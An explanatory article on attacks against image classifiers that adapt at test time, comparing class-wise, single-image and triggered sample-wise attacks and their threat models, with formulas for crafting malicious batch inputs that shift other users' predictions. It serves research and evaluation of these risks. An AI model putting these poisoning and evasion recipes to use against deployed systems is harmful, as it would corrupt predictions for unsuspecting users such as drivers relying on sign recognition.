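# Sample-wise and class-wise targeted attacks on classifiers that adapt after deployment

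## How a classifier adapts after deployment, and why inputs affect one another

An adaptive classifier keeps changing its parameters or internal statistics in response to the data it receives after deployment. Most research on attacking such systems concerns image classifiers that use test-time adaptation (TTA), which updates a trained model on unlabelled inputs while it is classifying them. The model usually takes inputs in batches and adapts to each batch as a whole. Images from different users can land in the same batch, so one user's images can change the result another user gets. An attacker can use this to push a whole class of images towards a chosen wrong label (a class-wise targeted attack), or to make the model misclassify only images that carry a chosen mark (a sample-wise targeted attack).

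### Why a trained classifier loses accuracy

A neural network turns an image into a label through a series of layers, each using the numbers the previous layer produced. Training fits each layer to the range of numbers that training images produce. Fog, a dirty lens or a different hospital scanner shifts those numbers, so the later layers receive values they process poorly.

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, the standard benchmark for how much image corruption reduces a classifier's accuracy. It applies 15 kinds of algorithmic corruption, from noise and blur to snow and JPEG compression, each at five severities, to the 50,000 validation photographs of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C do the same to the 10,000 test images in each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which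 contain much smaller pictures in 10 and 100 classes. ResNet-50, a widely used image network, misclassifies 23.9% of the clean ImageNet photographs. It misclassifies about 61% of the corrupted copies, according to *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (Schneider, Rusak and colleagues, 2020).

Papers test at different corruption severities, so severity is the first thing to check when comparing their results. *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-Time Adaptation* (Nguyen and Nguyen, 2026) uses all five severities on the CIFAR sets but only severity 3 on ImageNet-C. The CIFAR results in *Tent* (Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2020) are for severity 5 only.

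Retraining on labelled images of the new conditions would recover much of the lost accuracy, but no one has labelled any images of the fog when it arrives. The operator may also lack the original training data, because developers often distribute a model without it for reasons of privacy, bandwidth or profit. TTA uses only the trained model and the incoming images.

Other kinds of learning also produce adaptive classifiers. In federated learning, many devices train one shared model by sending updates computed on their own data. In continual learning, a model keeps training on new labelled tasks while trying to preserve its performance on old ones. Domain adaptation usually trains on labelled data from the old setting and unlabelled data from the new one. *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) compares TTA with continual learning and domain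 adaptation. They differ mainly in timing and labels, since the other two work offline on a whole dataset, whereas TTA has to make predictions on each batch as it arrives. An outsider's data can reach the model in all of these settings, but by different routes, so a result about attacks on TTA needs to be tested again before it is applied to the others.

### Recomputing the batch statistics

The first mechanism of TTA changes a component called batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced to speed up training. It rescales a network's internal values, one channel at a time (a channel is one of the many features a layer computes). For a batch of $m$ inputs with values $h_1, \dots, h_m$ in some channel,

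$$\mu = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} h_k, \qquad \sigma^2 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}(h_k-\mu)^2, \qquad z_i = \frac{h_i-\mu}{\sqrt{\sigma^2+\epsilon}}, \qquad y_i = \gamma z_i + \beta.$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift. In image networks, the averages run over pixel positions as well as images.

During training, $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ come from the current batch, so each example's output depends on the other examples in the batch. For deployment, Ioffe and Szegedy froze both statistics at values taken from the training data because they wanted "the output to depend only on the input, deterministically".

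TTA removes that property. In *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020) recompute $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$ on every batch the deployed model receives. This can remove the effect of a shift in the inputs. Suppose four inputs have values 2, 4, 6 and 8 in one channel, and fog adds 10 to each. The mean rises by 10 and the variance stays the same, so the normalised values passed to the next layer are the same as they were without fog.

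Now suppose that only the fourth value changes, from 8 to 16.

| Input | Value before | Normalised | Value after | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −1.34 | 2 | −0.93 |
| 2 | 4 | −0.45 | 4 | −0.56 |
| 3 | 6 | +0.45 | 6 | −0.19 |
| 4 | 8 | +1.34 | 16 | +1.67 |

The mean goes from 5 to 7 and the variance from 5 to 29. The third input still has a raw value of 6, but its normalised value drops from +0.45 to −0.19. Many networks set negative numbers to zero after normalisation. In such a network, with $\gamma=1$ and $\beta=0$, the third input now passes 0 to the next layer instead of 0.45. Under frozen statistics, the third input's normalised value would have stayed the same whatever the fourth input was.

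Nguyen and Nguyen trace this influence through the mean and the variance with the chain rule. Working out the derivatives, and ignoring $\epsilon$, gives the effect of input $j$ on a different input $i$:

$$\frac{\partial z_i}{\partial h_j} = -\frac{1 + z_i z_j}{m\,\sigma}.$$

In the example, each unit added to the fourth value at first lowers the third's normalised value by about 0.18. Because $m$ is in the denominator, a single input has little influence in a batch of 200. But shifts in the same direction add up, so the fraction of the batch that an attacker supplies matters a great deal. The effect also compounds with depth, because each layer computes its statistics from values that the layer below has already distorted.

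Schneider and colleagues blend the training and batch statistics, weighting them by $N/(N+n)$ and $n/(N+n)$ respectively, where $n$ is the number of images in the batch and $N$ is a setting. They did this because small batches give unreliable estimates, not to defend against attacks, but blending also weakens the coupling between inputs. If the training mean and variance were both 5 and $N$ were 16, the third input in the example would still move, but less far, ending at +0.19.

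The accuracy gains can be large. Schneider and colleagues raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.6% with batches of only eight images, and to 50.7% when they computed the statistics from all 50,000 images with the same corruption. However, Nado and colleagues found weaker results on more natural kinds of shift, and Schneider and colleagues found no benefit for networks pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images.

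### Learning from the model's own guesses

The second mechanism changes parameters. With no labels to learn from, it uses the model's own predictions as the teacher. TENT, the method of Wang and colleagues, lowers their entropy, a measure of how spread out the predicted probabilities are. If the model gives class $c$ the probability $p_c(x)$, then

$$H(x) = -\sum_{c} p_c(x)\log p_c(x), \qquad \theta_A \leftarrow \theta_A - \eta\,\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_A}\,\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}H(x_i),$$

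where $\eta$ is the step size and $\theta_A$ is the set of parameters open to change. For two classes, an even split has entropy 0.69 and a 90–10 split has 0.33, so the step makes the model more confident. In TENT, $\theta_A$ contains only the scales and shifts $\gamma$ and $\beta$, less than 1% of the model.

The case for entropy rests on experiments by Wang and colleagues, who showed that confident predictions are more often right and that entropy rises as corruption gets worse. On CIFAR-10-C, their unadapted network had an error rate of 40.8%. Recomputing the statistics lowered it to 17.3%, and TENT lowered it to 14.3%. On CIFAR-100-C, the three figures were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from recomputing the statistics, which also makes each prediction depend on the other inputs in the batch. At least on these benchmarks, an operator who freezes the statistics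 for safety loses most of the benefit of adaptation.

Pseudo-labelling, a close relative of entropy minimisation, treats the model's most probable class $\hat{y}$ as the true label and minimises $-\log p_{\hat{y}}(x)$. Many of these labels are wrong when the data distribution shifts. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, therefore replace the logarithmic loss with one that tolerates wrong labels better, $(1-p_{\hat{y}}(x)^q)/q$, with $q$ between 0 and 1. Its gradient is that of the logarithmic loss multiplied by $p_{\hat{y}}(x)^q$, so labels with low predicted probability have less effect on the model.

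Either way, adaptation reinforces the model's existing predictions, which can be confident and wrong. *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) reports that on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures with backgrounds that can mislead, the most confident quarter of predictions was the least accurate within the worst-performing group of images. When Wang and colleagues used TENT to adapt a model from handwritten digits to photographs of house numbers, its error rate rose from 71.3% to 79.8%. A model can also achieve low entropy by giving every image the same label with full confidence. *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) reports that a network collapsed in this way under severe noise, with no attacker involved.

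The gradient step is a second path by which inputs affect one another. Every image in the batch contributes to one update of shared parameters, which the model then uses for all inputs. Group and layer normalisation compute their statistics within each image, which removes the first path but not this one. The effect of the gradient step also lasts longer, because the changed parameters carry over to later batches until someone resets the model.

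The two paths can also differ in timing. Recomputed statistics affect the current batch. By default, TENT predicts before it takes the gradient step, so that step first affects the next batch. Nguyen and Nguyen instead model a service that updates before it answers, as do Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) in *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*. A tester needs to know which order the real system follows, because the order determines whose answers a malicious batch can affect.

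### The adaptation methods that attack papers use

Seven methods recur in the literature on attacks.

- TeBN is the method of Nado and colleagues: it recomputes the normalisation statistics on each batch and changes nothing else.
- TENT adds one entropy-lowering step per batch on the scales and shifts.
- RPL, from Rusak and colleagues, fits the model's own labels with the error-tolerant loss.
- EATA, from Niu and colleagues in 2022, takes the entropy step only on confident images whose predictions differ from the running average of earlier ones, and penalises changes to parameters that matter for ordinary images.
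- SAR, from Niu and colleagues in 2023, drops high-entropy images, looks for parameters at which entropy stays low even after a small nudge, and resets the model when average entropy falls so low that collapse is likely. A successor, described in *Adapt in the Wild* (2025), also constrains the network's internal features to prevent collapse.
- DeYO, the method of *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, destroys the object's shape, for instance by shuffling patches of the image, and favours images for which the predicted label then loses much of its probability.
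- CoTTA keeps a moving average of the model's weights, so that one batch shifts the model only slightly; Nguyen and Nguyen try it as a defence.

Niu and colleagues built SAR for networks with group or layer normalisation because they had identified batch normalisation as a main cause of instability. Nguyen and Nguyen attack SAR on networks with batch normalisation, so their results provide little evidence about SAR in its recommended form.

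### Altering one's own input and altering someone else's answer

Attackers who want their images to look ordinary work within a perturbation budget, a cap on how far any pixel value may move. In symbols, the limit is $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le \epsilon$, where $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\epsilon$ is now the budget. Colour values usually run from 0 to 255, so a budget of 8/255 lets each value move by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. Nguyen and Nguyen allow 16/255 in their main experiments and also try 8/255 and 4/255, with less success at the smaller budgets. In most of their experiments, Wu and colleagues require only that the image be valid. Attacks within a budget test the worst case, in which someone picks the most harmful small change for a particular model. Corruption benchmarks such as ImageNet-C measure average performance under changes that were not chosen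 to fool the model, so a good score on them is not evidence that the model resists attack.

The budget applies to the images the attacker submits. In the older and better-known evasion attack, the model $f_\theta$ stays fixed and the attacker looks for a $\delta$ that makes $f_\theta(x+\delta)$ wrong, so the altered image is also the misclassified one. When the model adapts, an attacker can alter an image $x_a$ to change the answer on somebody else's image $x$. The batch containing $x_a+\delta$ changes $\theta$ to $\theta'$, and $f_{\theta'}(x)$ is wrong even though nobody altered $x$.

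*On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Label-Free Test-Time Adaptation* (Rifat, Ashdown and colleagues, 2025) explains the difference using two kinds of risk. Boundary risk is the chance that the model classifies an image correctly but some small alteration would change the result. Natural risk is the chance that the model misclassifies an unaltered image. Evasion exploits the boundary risk of a fixed model, whereas malicious images in a batch that the model adapts to can raise both risks for the other images in that batch.

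To test whether inputs affect one another in a running system, an evaluator can submit the same image twice, restoring the model to the same starting state each time and changing only the other images in the batch. A model with frozen parameters and statistics must give the same prediction for that image both times, but an adaptive classifier may give different ones, even if an attacker has not manipulated any of the images.

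## Deciding which inputs an attack is meant to change

An attack on an adaptive classifier can target every other user's images, one class, a single image, or all images that carry a certain mark. The success rate means something different in each case, so an evaluator needs to know which images each attack targets before comparing rates.

### Four aims

Take a single batch and let $U$ be the images in it that come from people other than the attacker. Each image $x$ has a true class $y(x)$. Write $f_0(x)$ for the answer the model would give without the attack and $f_1(x)$ for its answer under attack, in both cases after adapting to the batch. Depending on the aim, the attacker also picks a source class $s$, a particular image $x^*$ or a trigger $\tau$. The four target sets are

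$$T_{\text{all}} = U, \qquad T_{\text{class}} = \{x \in U : y(x) = s\},$$

$$T_{\text{one}} = \{x^*\}, \qquad T_{\text{trigger}} = \{x \in U : x \text{ carries } \tau\}.$$

An indiscriminate attack aims at $T_{\text{all}}$ and succeeds on an image if the classifier gives any wrong answer, $f_1(x) \neq y(x)$. The other three attacks have a target label $t$ and succeed on an image only if $f_1(x) = t$. An evaluator should leave out images whose true class is $t$, since a correct answer on those would count as a success.

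Suppose many owners' cars send photographs of road signs to one shared classifier. A batch contains 200 photographs, 40 of them from an attacker. The other 160 include 20 photographs of stop signs and eight of signs with a yellow sticker. Three of those eight show stop signs.

| Aim | Target photographs | Number | Answer the attacker wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indiscriminate | everyone else's | 160 | anything wrong |
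| Class-wise targeted | all stop signs | 20 | "speed limit 80" |
| Single-input targeted | one car's photograph of one stop sign | 1 | "speed limit 80" |
| Sample-wise targeted | all signs with the sticker | 8 | "speed limit 80" |

Both a class-wise and a sample-wise attack should change the answers on the three stop signs that carry the sticker, so a test that uses only those signs cannot distinguish the two attacks. Only the class-wise attack should change the answers on the 17 stop signs without a sticker, and only the sample-wise attack should change the answers on the five stickered signs of other kinds, so photographs from either group can distinguish them.

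A model that has collapsed and predicts "speed limit 80" for every image would score 100% on all three targeted aims. A definition that covers only the target images is therefore incomplete, because a selective attack must also leave the predictions for other images unchanged.

### What a sample-wise attack has to leave alone

Nguyen and Nguyen build the missing half into their definition of a sample-wise attack. Put strictly, the attack has to satisfy two conditions:

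$$f_1(x) = t \ \text{ for all } x \in T_{\text{trigger}}, \qquad f_1(x) = f_0(x) \ \text{ for all } x \in U \setminus T_{\text{trigger}}.$$

An ideal sample-wise attack makes the model give the target label to images with the trigger and leaves its answers to all other images unchanged, even when they are wrong. If fog makes the model read a "speed limit 30" sign without the trigger as "speed limit 50", the attack leaves the mistake in place, because the operator would have seen the same mistake in fog without an attack.

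Nguyen and Nguyen word the condition on other images more loosely. They ask only that the model's behaviour on those images stay close to what it would have been without the attack, and they often describe this in terms of the overall distribution of predictions. The difference can matter a lot to users. If an attack made the model label ten stop signs as yield signs and ten yield signs as stop signs, the total for each label would stay the same, but the predictions for 20 photographs would have changed. An attack can therefore be hard to notice without being selective, and a paper should state which of these properties it tested.

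The wish to spare bystanders is older than the triggered attack. Wu and colleagues call their method the Distribution Invading Attack (DIA) and give it three possible aims: indiscriminate, targeted at one image, and "stealthy targeted". For the stealthy version, the attacker minimises

$$\mathcal{L}\big(f_1(x^*),\, t\big) + \omega\, \mathcal{L}\big(f_1(\text{other benign images}),\, \text{their true labels}\big),$$

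where $\mathcal{L}$ is the usual classification loss, here applied to the model's predicted probabilities, and $\omega$ sets how much the bystanders count. This rewards correct answers on the other images, whereas Nguyen and Nguyen want unchanged ones. In the fog example, Wu and colleagues' attacker would be happy for the model to start reading the "speed limit 30" sign correctly. What Nguyen and Nguyen add is the use of a mark to pick out the targets.

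Unlike the other three aims, this one also requires somebody to alter the target images. Formally, the trigger is a function that takes an image and returns a marked version of it, for example by adding a patch or a faint wave pattern across the whole picture. The mark could be a physical sticker that a victim's camera photographs, or something in digital content that the attacker supplied and the victim's software passes on. The mark has little effect without the attacker's other images in the batch. In Nguyen and Nguyen's main experiments, marked images got the target label less than 4% of the time without the attack.

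### Were the earlier attacks class-wise?

Nguyen and Nguyen present their work as a move from class-wise to sample-wise targeting. They classify the selectivity of three earlier attacks as "global/class-wise": DIA, the Feature Collapse Attack (FCA) of Rifat and colleagues, and Realistic Test-Time Data Poisoning (RTTDP), from *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2024). In most of the paper they drop "global" and call the three attacks "class-wise targeted". In an appendix, they write that existing attacks mainly show untargeted damage, then call them class-wise a few sentences later.

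The label is wrong for FCA. Rifat and colleagues state that their attacker wants to degrade predictions on the benign part of the batch indiscriminately. The attacker maximises the loss over all benign images, with no source class or target label. Rifat and colleagues score the attack by how much the error rate on those images rises.

DIA does have a targeted version, but its target is a single image. For each batch of 200, Wu and colleagues pick one benign image and one wrong label at random, and count a success if the model gives that image that label. This is narrower than a class-wise attack, and narrower than a sample-wise one too. (The name "sample-wise" invites confusion here. It sounds like an attack on one sample, but Nguyen and Nguyen's attack aims at every marked image, however many there are.)

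Nguyen and Nguyen argue that pushing some images towards a label also pulls similar benign images towards it, so DIA may affect the rest of the target's class too. This is plausible, but it would be a side effect rather than the attacker's aim, and DIA's success rate cannot test it because it counts only the chosen image. The difference between attacking an image and attacking its class also depends on the dataset. If the classes are evenly mixed, a target image in a batch of 200 shares its class with about 20 others on CIFAR-10, two on CIFAR-100 and 0.2 on ImageNet. In most ImageNet batches, the target is therefore the only member of its class, so attacking the image is the same as attacking the class.

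RTTDP comes closest to deserving the label, because one of its two objectives assigns a wrong class to each true class. Su and colleagues keep a running average $C_{k,q}$ of the probability that the model gives to class $q$ when the true class is $k$. They then look for the mapping that maximises

$$\sum_{k}\sum_{q} C_{k,q}\,M_{k,q},$$

where $M_{k,q}$ is 1 if true class $k$ maps to wrong class $q$ and 0 otherwise. No class may map to itself, and no two classes may share a wrong class. Suppose that there are only three kinds of sign, with these averages:

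| True class | Probability of "stop" | Probability of "yield" | Probability of "no entry" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | – | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Yield | 0.1 | – | 0.3 |
| No entry | 0.5 | 0.1 | – |

Only two mappings obey the rules. Sending stop to yield, yield to no entry and no entry to stop gives a total of 0.2 + 0.3 + 0.5 = 1.0. The reverse mapping gives 0.4 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.6. The attack uses the mapping with the higher total, so it pushes stop signs towards "yield", even though the model confuses them more often with "no entry". Su and colleagues forbid shared wrong classes because the attack otherwise tends to push images towards whichever wrong class the model is already prone to predict. The model may then collapse onto that class, and adaptation methods that encourage varied predictions give such images less weight.

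This objective works class by class, but it differs from the usual class-wise targeted attack. The model's existing confusions determine the wrong class, not the attacker's wishes. The attacker applies the mapping to their own images and relies on the damage carrying over to other people's. Su and colleagues also score the result by the error rate on benign images, which they call the "attack success rate", so a stop sign misclassified as "no entry" counts as much as one misclassified as "yield". RTTDP's other objective spreads the probability evenly over all the wrong classes, without linking particular classes.

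The mapping also weakens one of Nguyen and Nguyen's arguments against class-wise attacks, that they inevitably produce a conspicuous spike in one label. If a batch had equal numbers of each class and every image followed RTTDP's mapping, every answer would be wrong but each label would be as common as before. Moving one source class to one target label does produce a spike, but its size depends on how common the source class is. With ten equally common classes, the target label's share of the answers would rise from 10% to 20%. With 1,000 classes, it would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, too small a change to notice in a batch of 200.

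Still, the label is partly justified. None of the three earlier attacks uses a trigger, so an attacker can't use them to target stop signs with stickers without affecting plain ones. DIA would also be easy to turn into a class-wise attack by replacing the single target image in its loss with all the images of a source class. But the main experiments on DIA, FCA and RTTDP do not measure how often a chosen source class ends up with a chosen target label.

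The loose label affects how to read Nguyen and Nguyen's comparisons. They ran FCA and RTTDP in their original form and counted how often marked images got the target label. On CIFAR-10-C, this happened between 5% and 9% of the time. The original FCA has no target label, and RTTDP does not let the attacker choose one. The low rates confirm that these attacks do not do the sample-wise job, but they do not measure how well the attacks do what they were designed to do.

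### Similar terms in the backdoor literature

The idea of a trigger comes from research on backdoor attacks, in which the attacker interferes with training so that the finished model responds to a secret mark. Some terms in that research sound confusingly like the ones above.

*LOTUS* (Cheng, Tao and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes backdoors by the classes on which the trigger works. A universal backdoor makes the model assign the target label to any image carrying the trigger, while a label-specific backdoor works on only one victim class. Nguyen and Nguyen's attack has the same aim as a universal backdoor, and they drew their marked test images from different classes, as that aim requires. But a backdoor is already in the model when the operator receives it, whereas Nguyen and Nguyen attack a clean model while it adapts.

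LOTUS, the attack that Cheng and colleagues propose, is label-specific and then narrower still. It divides the victim class into several groups and gives each group its own trigger. For group $P_i$ with trigger $\tau_i$, the target set is

$$\{x : y(x) = s, \ x \in P_i, \ x \text{ carries } \tau_i \text{ and no other trigger}\}.$$

An attack can choose its targets by class and by trigger at once, so some attacks are not purely class-wise or sample-wise. For example, a yellow sticker might work only on stop signs photographed by day, and a blue one only on stop signs photographed at night. A yellow sticker on a yield sign should do nothing.

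LOTUS also shows that an attack aimed at some inputs can affect others. Cheng and colleagues first used simple data poisoning on CIFAR-10, training the model to respond to each trigger on its own group. The model instead learned to react to any trigger, and every trigger and combination of triggers worked on every group at least 92% of the time. They had to add training images with the wrong triggers, labelled with the true class, to confine each trigger to its group. Even then, across four datasets, the right trigger succeeded on 92% to 94% of victim-class images but also on 11% to 20% of images from other classes. These figures come from backdoors that the attacker built in during training, so they do not predict how often a trigger would affect unintended inputs in an adaptive classifier, but they are a good reason to measure it.

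"Sample-specific" is the term most likely to mislead. In the backdoor literature, a sample-specific trigger is one whose pattern differs from image to image. "Sample-wise", in Nguyen and Nguyen's sense, refers to which images the attack should change. Their two main triggers, a patch in the corners and a wave pattern over the whole picture, look the same on every image. An attack can be both sample-wise and sample-specific. In an additional experiment, Nguyen and Nguyen used WaNet, a trigger that slightly warps the picture, so the change in each pixel depends on what the picture shows. Cheng and colleagues list WaNet among the sample-specific attacks.

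### Questions for placing an attack

The name that a paper gives its attack is a poor guide to any of this. These questions should be enough to place it:

1. Whose answers does the attacker want to change? If only the attacker's own altered image is misclassified, the attack is ordinary evasion, even if the model happens to be adaptive.
2. What makes an image a target: being in the batch, belonging to a class, being one particular image, or carrying a mark? If the paper combines several of these, as LOTUS does, all of them belong in the definition.
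3. Who or what picks the wrong label? The attacker may choose it, the attack may derive it from the model's own confusions, or any error may count.
4. What should happen to everyone else's images? The paper may not say, or it may want them to stay correct, to keep the same answers, or only to keep the same overall mix of labels.
5. Do the test images match the stated aim? For a sample-wise attack, they should include marked images from several classes and unmarked images from the same classes.
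6. What does the "success rate" count? In DIA's targeted experiments it is the share of chosen images that get the target label, while in RTTDP it is the error rate on all benign images, which is above zero even when nobody attacks.
7. When does the attacker act? If the model already responds to the trigger before it has adapted to anything, the problem is a backdoor from training, and switching off adaptation will not remove it.

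## Stating what the attacker knows, sees and controls

Two attacks with the same aim can require very different access. One attacker may have an insider who copies the model after every update, while another has only an ordinary user account. A threat model lists such assumptions, and an attack's success rate holds only under the assumptions it was measured with. For an adaptive classifier, the threat model must state what the attacker knows about the current model, whether they can see other users' inputs and whether they have true labels. It must also specify the attacker's share of the inputs, the perturbation budget, the timing and, for a triggered attack, who puts the trigger on the victim's image.

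### How much each kind of access is worth

A white-box attacker has the model's current parameters. A grey-box attacker has the architecture and the parameters from before adaptation, perhaps because the operator started from a public model. This copy of the model goes out of date as the deployed model adapts. Su and colleagues let their attacker update the copy after each submission by training it to match the probabilities that the service returned for the attacker's own images.

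On CIFAR-10-C, the error rate on other people's images averaged about 19% across TENT, EATA and SAR without an attack. With one of the two attack objectives, images crafted on the original parameters raised it to 28%, images crafted on the refreshed copy to 42%, and images crafted on the true current parameters to 45%. An ordinary user could therefore get most of the benefit of white-box access if the service returns probabilities and not just a label.

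Rifat and colleagues found a smaller effect from out-of-date parameters. When FCA used the original parameters instead of the latest ones, the error rate it caused on CIFAR-10-C fell by only 2 to 3 percentage points. A likely reason is that their attacker lacked only the current parameters and could still tune the malicious images to the other images in the batch.

True labels made a bigger difference, at least for DIA. Rifat and colleagues reran it with the model's own predictions in place of the true labels. On CIFAR-10-C with TENT, the error rate was 19.7% without an attack, 33.6% when DIA had true labels and 20.7% when it had only predictions. On ImageNet-C, the corresponding rates were 42.3%, 50.7% and 45.1%. They argue that even an insider who can read users' images will find no labels, because nobody has labelled them. An insider could perhaps label a few dozen photographs by eye,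 but would have to finish before the model processed the batch. The objection doesn't apply to DIA's attack on a single image, which needs only the target label, or to labels for the attacker's own images, which the attacker chooses.

The attacker share determines how much traffic the attacker must generate. If the service mixes everyone's inputs evenly, an attacker who wants a share $\alpha$ of every batch has to send

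$$n_{\text{attacker}} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\, n_{\text{others}}$$

images. If other users send 100,000 images a day, a 5% share takes about 5,300 images a day, a 20% share takes 25,000, and a half share takes 100,000.

### TePA: poisoning a model without seeing it

Because an adaptive classifier keeps its changes from one batch to the next, an attacker can also harm people whose images arrive later. Cong, He and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models*, using an indiscriminate attack called TePA. Their attacker can submit images and knows which adaptation method the operator uses, but cannot see the model's architecture, parameters or outputs. The attacker instead trains a surrogate (stand-in) model on data similar to the operator's training data.

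The recipe for a malicious image depends on the adaptation method. Against TENT and RPL, the attacker looks for the small change that makes the surrogate $f_s$ as unsure as possible:

$$\delta = \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \le 32/255} H\big(f_s(x+\delta)\big),$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. Test-time training (TTT) adapts by practising a side task, guessing how far an image has been rotated, so the attacker looks for a change that spoils the surrogate's guesses at every angle. Dynamic unsupervised adaptation (DUA) keeps a running average of the normalisation statistics. Random noise is enough to disturb that average, so the attacker doesn't need a surrogate at all.

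Cong and colleagues submitted such images and then measured accuracy on 1,000 separate ones. Ten noisy images cut the accuracy of a model using DUA from 76.2% to 41.8% on clean CIFAR-100 pictures. Models using TENT or RPL lost much less accuracy, falling by 12.5 and 7.7 points respectively on foggy CIFAR-10 pictures after 40 batches of 200 malicious images each. The difference makes sense because TENT and RPL recompute their statistics on every new batch, so later users are affected only by the changes to the scales and shifts, whereas DUA passes on the distorted statistics.

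The damage also fades as ordinary images arrive. In a test of DUA on blurred pictures, accuracy was 66.2% when 500 malicious images came before 500 ordinary ones, and 44.4% when they came after. Cong and colleagues assume that the attacker can't control the order, so the harm depends partly on when the malicious images happen to arrive.

It is less clear how closely the attacker's data has to resemble the operator's. Cong and colleagues report that they trained the surrogate on shrunken ImageNet pictures, none of which were in the target's training set. Su and colleagues, citing the code released with TePA, report that the surrogate was trained on the CIFAR-10 training set itself. If Su and colleagues are right, the experiments gave the attacker more than the threat model allows.

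### RIP: resubmitting the model's mistakes

In *R.I.P* ("reusing of incorrect predictions"), Hoang, Vo and Do (2024) propose an attack that also needs no surrogate. The attacker submits labelled images of one class, such as stop signs, and repeatedly resubmits the ones the model gets wrong. The only feedback the attacker needs is the predicted label. The attacker never alters the images, so a detector that looks for adversarial noise won't catch the attack.

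Recent adaptation methods commonly train the model on randomly flipped, recoloured or blurred copies of each image, with the model's own prediction as the label, and the attack exploits this. If the model classifies a stop sign as a yield sign, it is then trained to classify the copies as yield signs too. This moves the boundary between the two classes further into the stop-sign region, so the model misclassifies more stop signs and the attacker has more mistakes to resubmit.

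Hoang and colleagues ran the attack against seven adaptation methods for 500 rounds of 64 images, or 32,000 submissions. The average error rate per class rose by 3 to 14 points on CIFAR-10-C, by 1 to 21 points on CIFAR-100-C, and by at most 7 points on ImageNet-C. CoTTA was among the least affected methods.

They conclude that RIP can succeed only against methods that use random augmentation, but their results suggest that augmentation may be necessary for collapse and not for serious damage. EATA does not train on augmented copies, yet its error rate on CIFAR-100-C rose from 29.3% to 42.5%. In their simulation of a simple two-class model, the boundary still shifted without augmentation, although the model did not collapse.

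RIP is class-wise but not targeted. The attacker picks the class to damage, and the model drifts towards whichever wrong label it already tends to give that class.

### The six threat models compared

The table gives the assumptions behind each attack's main results. They come from the paper that introduced the attack, except for RTTDP's attacker share and budget, which come from Nguyen and Nguyen, who adopted both.

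| Assumption | DIA | TePA | RTTDP | FCA | RIP | Sample-wise attack (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the model | Current parameters | Adaptation method and similar training data | Architecture and initial parameters | Current parameters and adaptation method | None | Architecture and initial parameters |
| Answers to the attacker's own inputs | Not needed | Not needed | Probabilities | Not needed | Predicted labels | Not needed |
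| Sight of other users' inputs | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| True labels | For other users' images, in two of three aims | Only to train the surrogate | For own images | None | For own images | None |
| Attacker share | 5% in ImageNet-C tests | Whole batches in main tests | Half | 20% | Whole batches for 500 rounds | Half |
| Perturbation budget | None in most tests | 32/255 | 16/255 | 8/255 | No alteration | 16/255 |
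| Whose answers change | Same batch | Later users | Same and later batches | Same batch | Later users | Same batch |
| Trigger on the victim's image | No | No | No | No | No | Yes, placed physically or upstream |

The usual black-, grey- and white-box labels are a poor substitute for such a table. Rifat and colleagues call TePA black-box, Su and colleagues and Nguyen and Nguyen call it grey-box, and Hoang and colleagues call it white-box. Its attacker has neither the current nor the initial parameters, so "black-box" fits best, but that label doesn't show that the attacker needs similar training data.

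Nguyen and Nguyen's comparison table also wrongly lists FCA as a grey-box attack without access to user data. In FCA's main experiments, a malicious insider supplies the latest parameters, and the attacker has to read the benign images in the batch because the attack's loss is a sum over them. The grey-box version, which withholds the current parameters, is a supplementary test. The mistake affects how to read the comparison between the two attacks, because Nguyen and Nguyen test FCA under rules that hide other users' inputs, which FCA needs to compute its loss.

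### What counts as a realistic attack

Su and colleagues designed RTTDP because they thought that earlier papers had exaggerated the danger by giving the attacker too much. They make four demands of a realistic attack:

- The attacker may know the architecture and the initial parameters but not the current ones, because the model updates on the operator's servers.
- The attacker sees only their own inputs, as in an ordinary cloud service. DIA's attacker can fit the malicious images to the very images on which the experiment then measures success, and this says little about the harm to anyone else.
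- Every query counts towards the attacker's budget, since repeated queries from one user may raise an alarm. Many black-box attacks on fixed models estimate the effect of small changes by querying the model again and again. That doesn't work here anyway, because each query changes the model.
- The malicious images arrive during adaptation, mixed with other people's. The attacker may not take over the whole stream or inject everything before adaptation starts.

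DIA and the later FCA fail these standards both on what the attacker knows and on whether it sees other users' inputs. Su and colleagues fault TePA for attacking "offline", before adaptation on ordinary images begins. This is true of its main experiments, but Cong and colleagues also tested streams that mixed malicious and ordinary samples. When each test sample had a 20% chance of being malicious, TENT's accuracy fell by 4.9 points on foggy pictures and by 11.6 points on pictures with altered contrast. RIP meets the standards for what the attacker knows and sees, but Hoang and colleagues acknowledge that it occupies the stream for a long time.

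The argument that the risk was overstated holds for some attacks and some adaptation methods. Under Su and colleagues' stricter rules, with the malicious batches spread evenly through the stream, DIA raised the average error rate across seven methods on CIFAR-10-C from 18.3% to only 20.1%, and no attack raised CoTTA's error rate by more than two points. When the malicious batches came in a burst instead, the largest rise for CoTTA was 4.7 points. But Su and colleagues' own attack raised TENT's error rate from 19.7% to 73.9% under the same rules.

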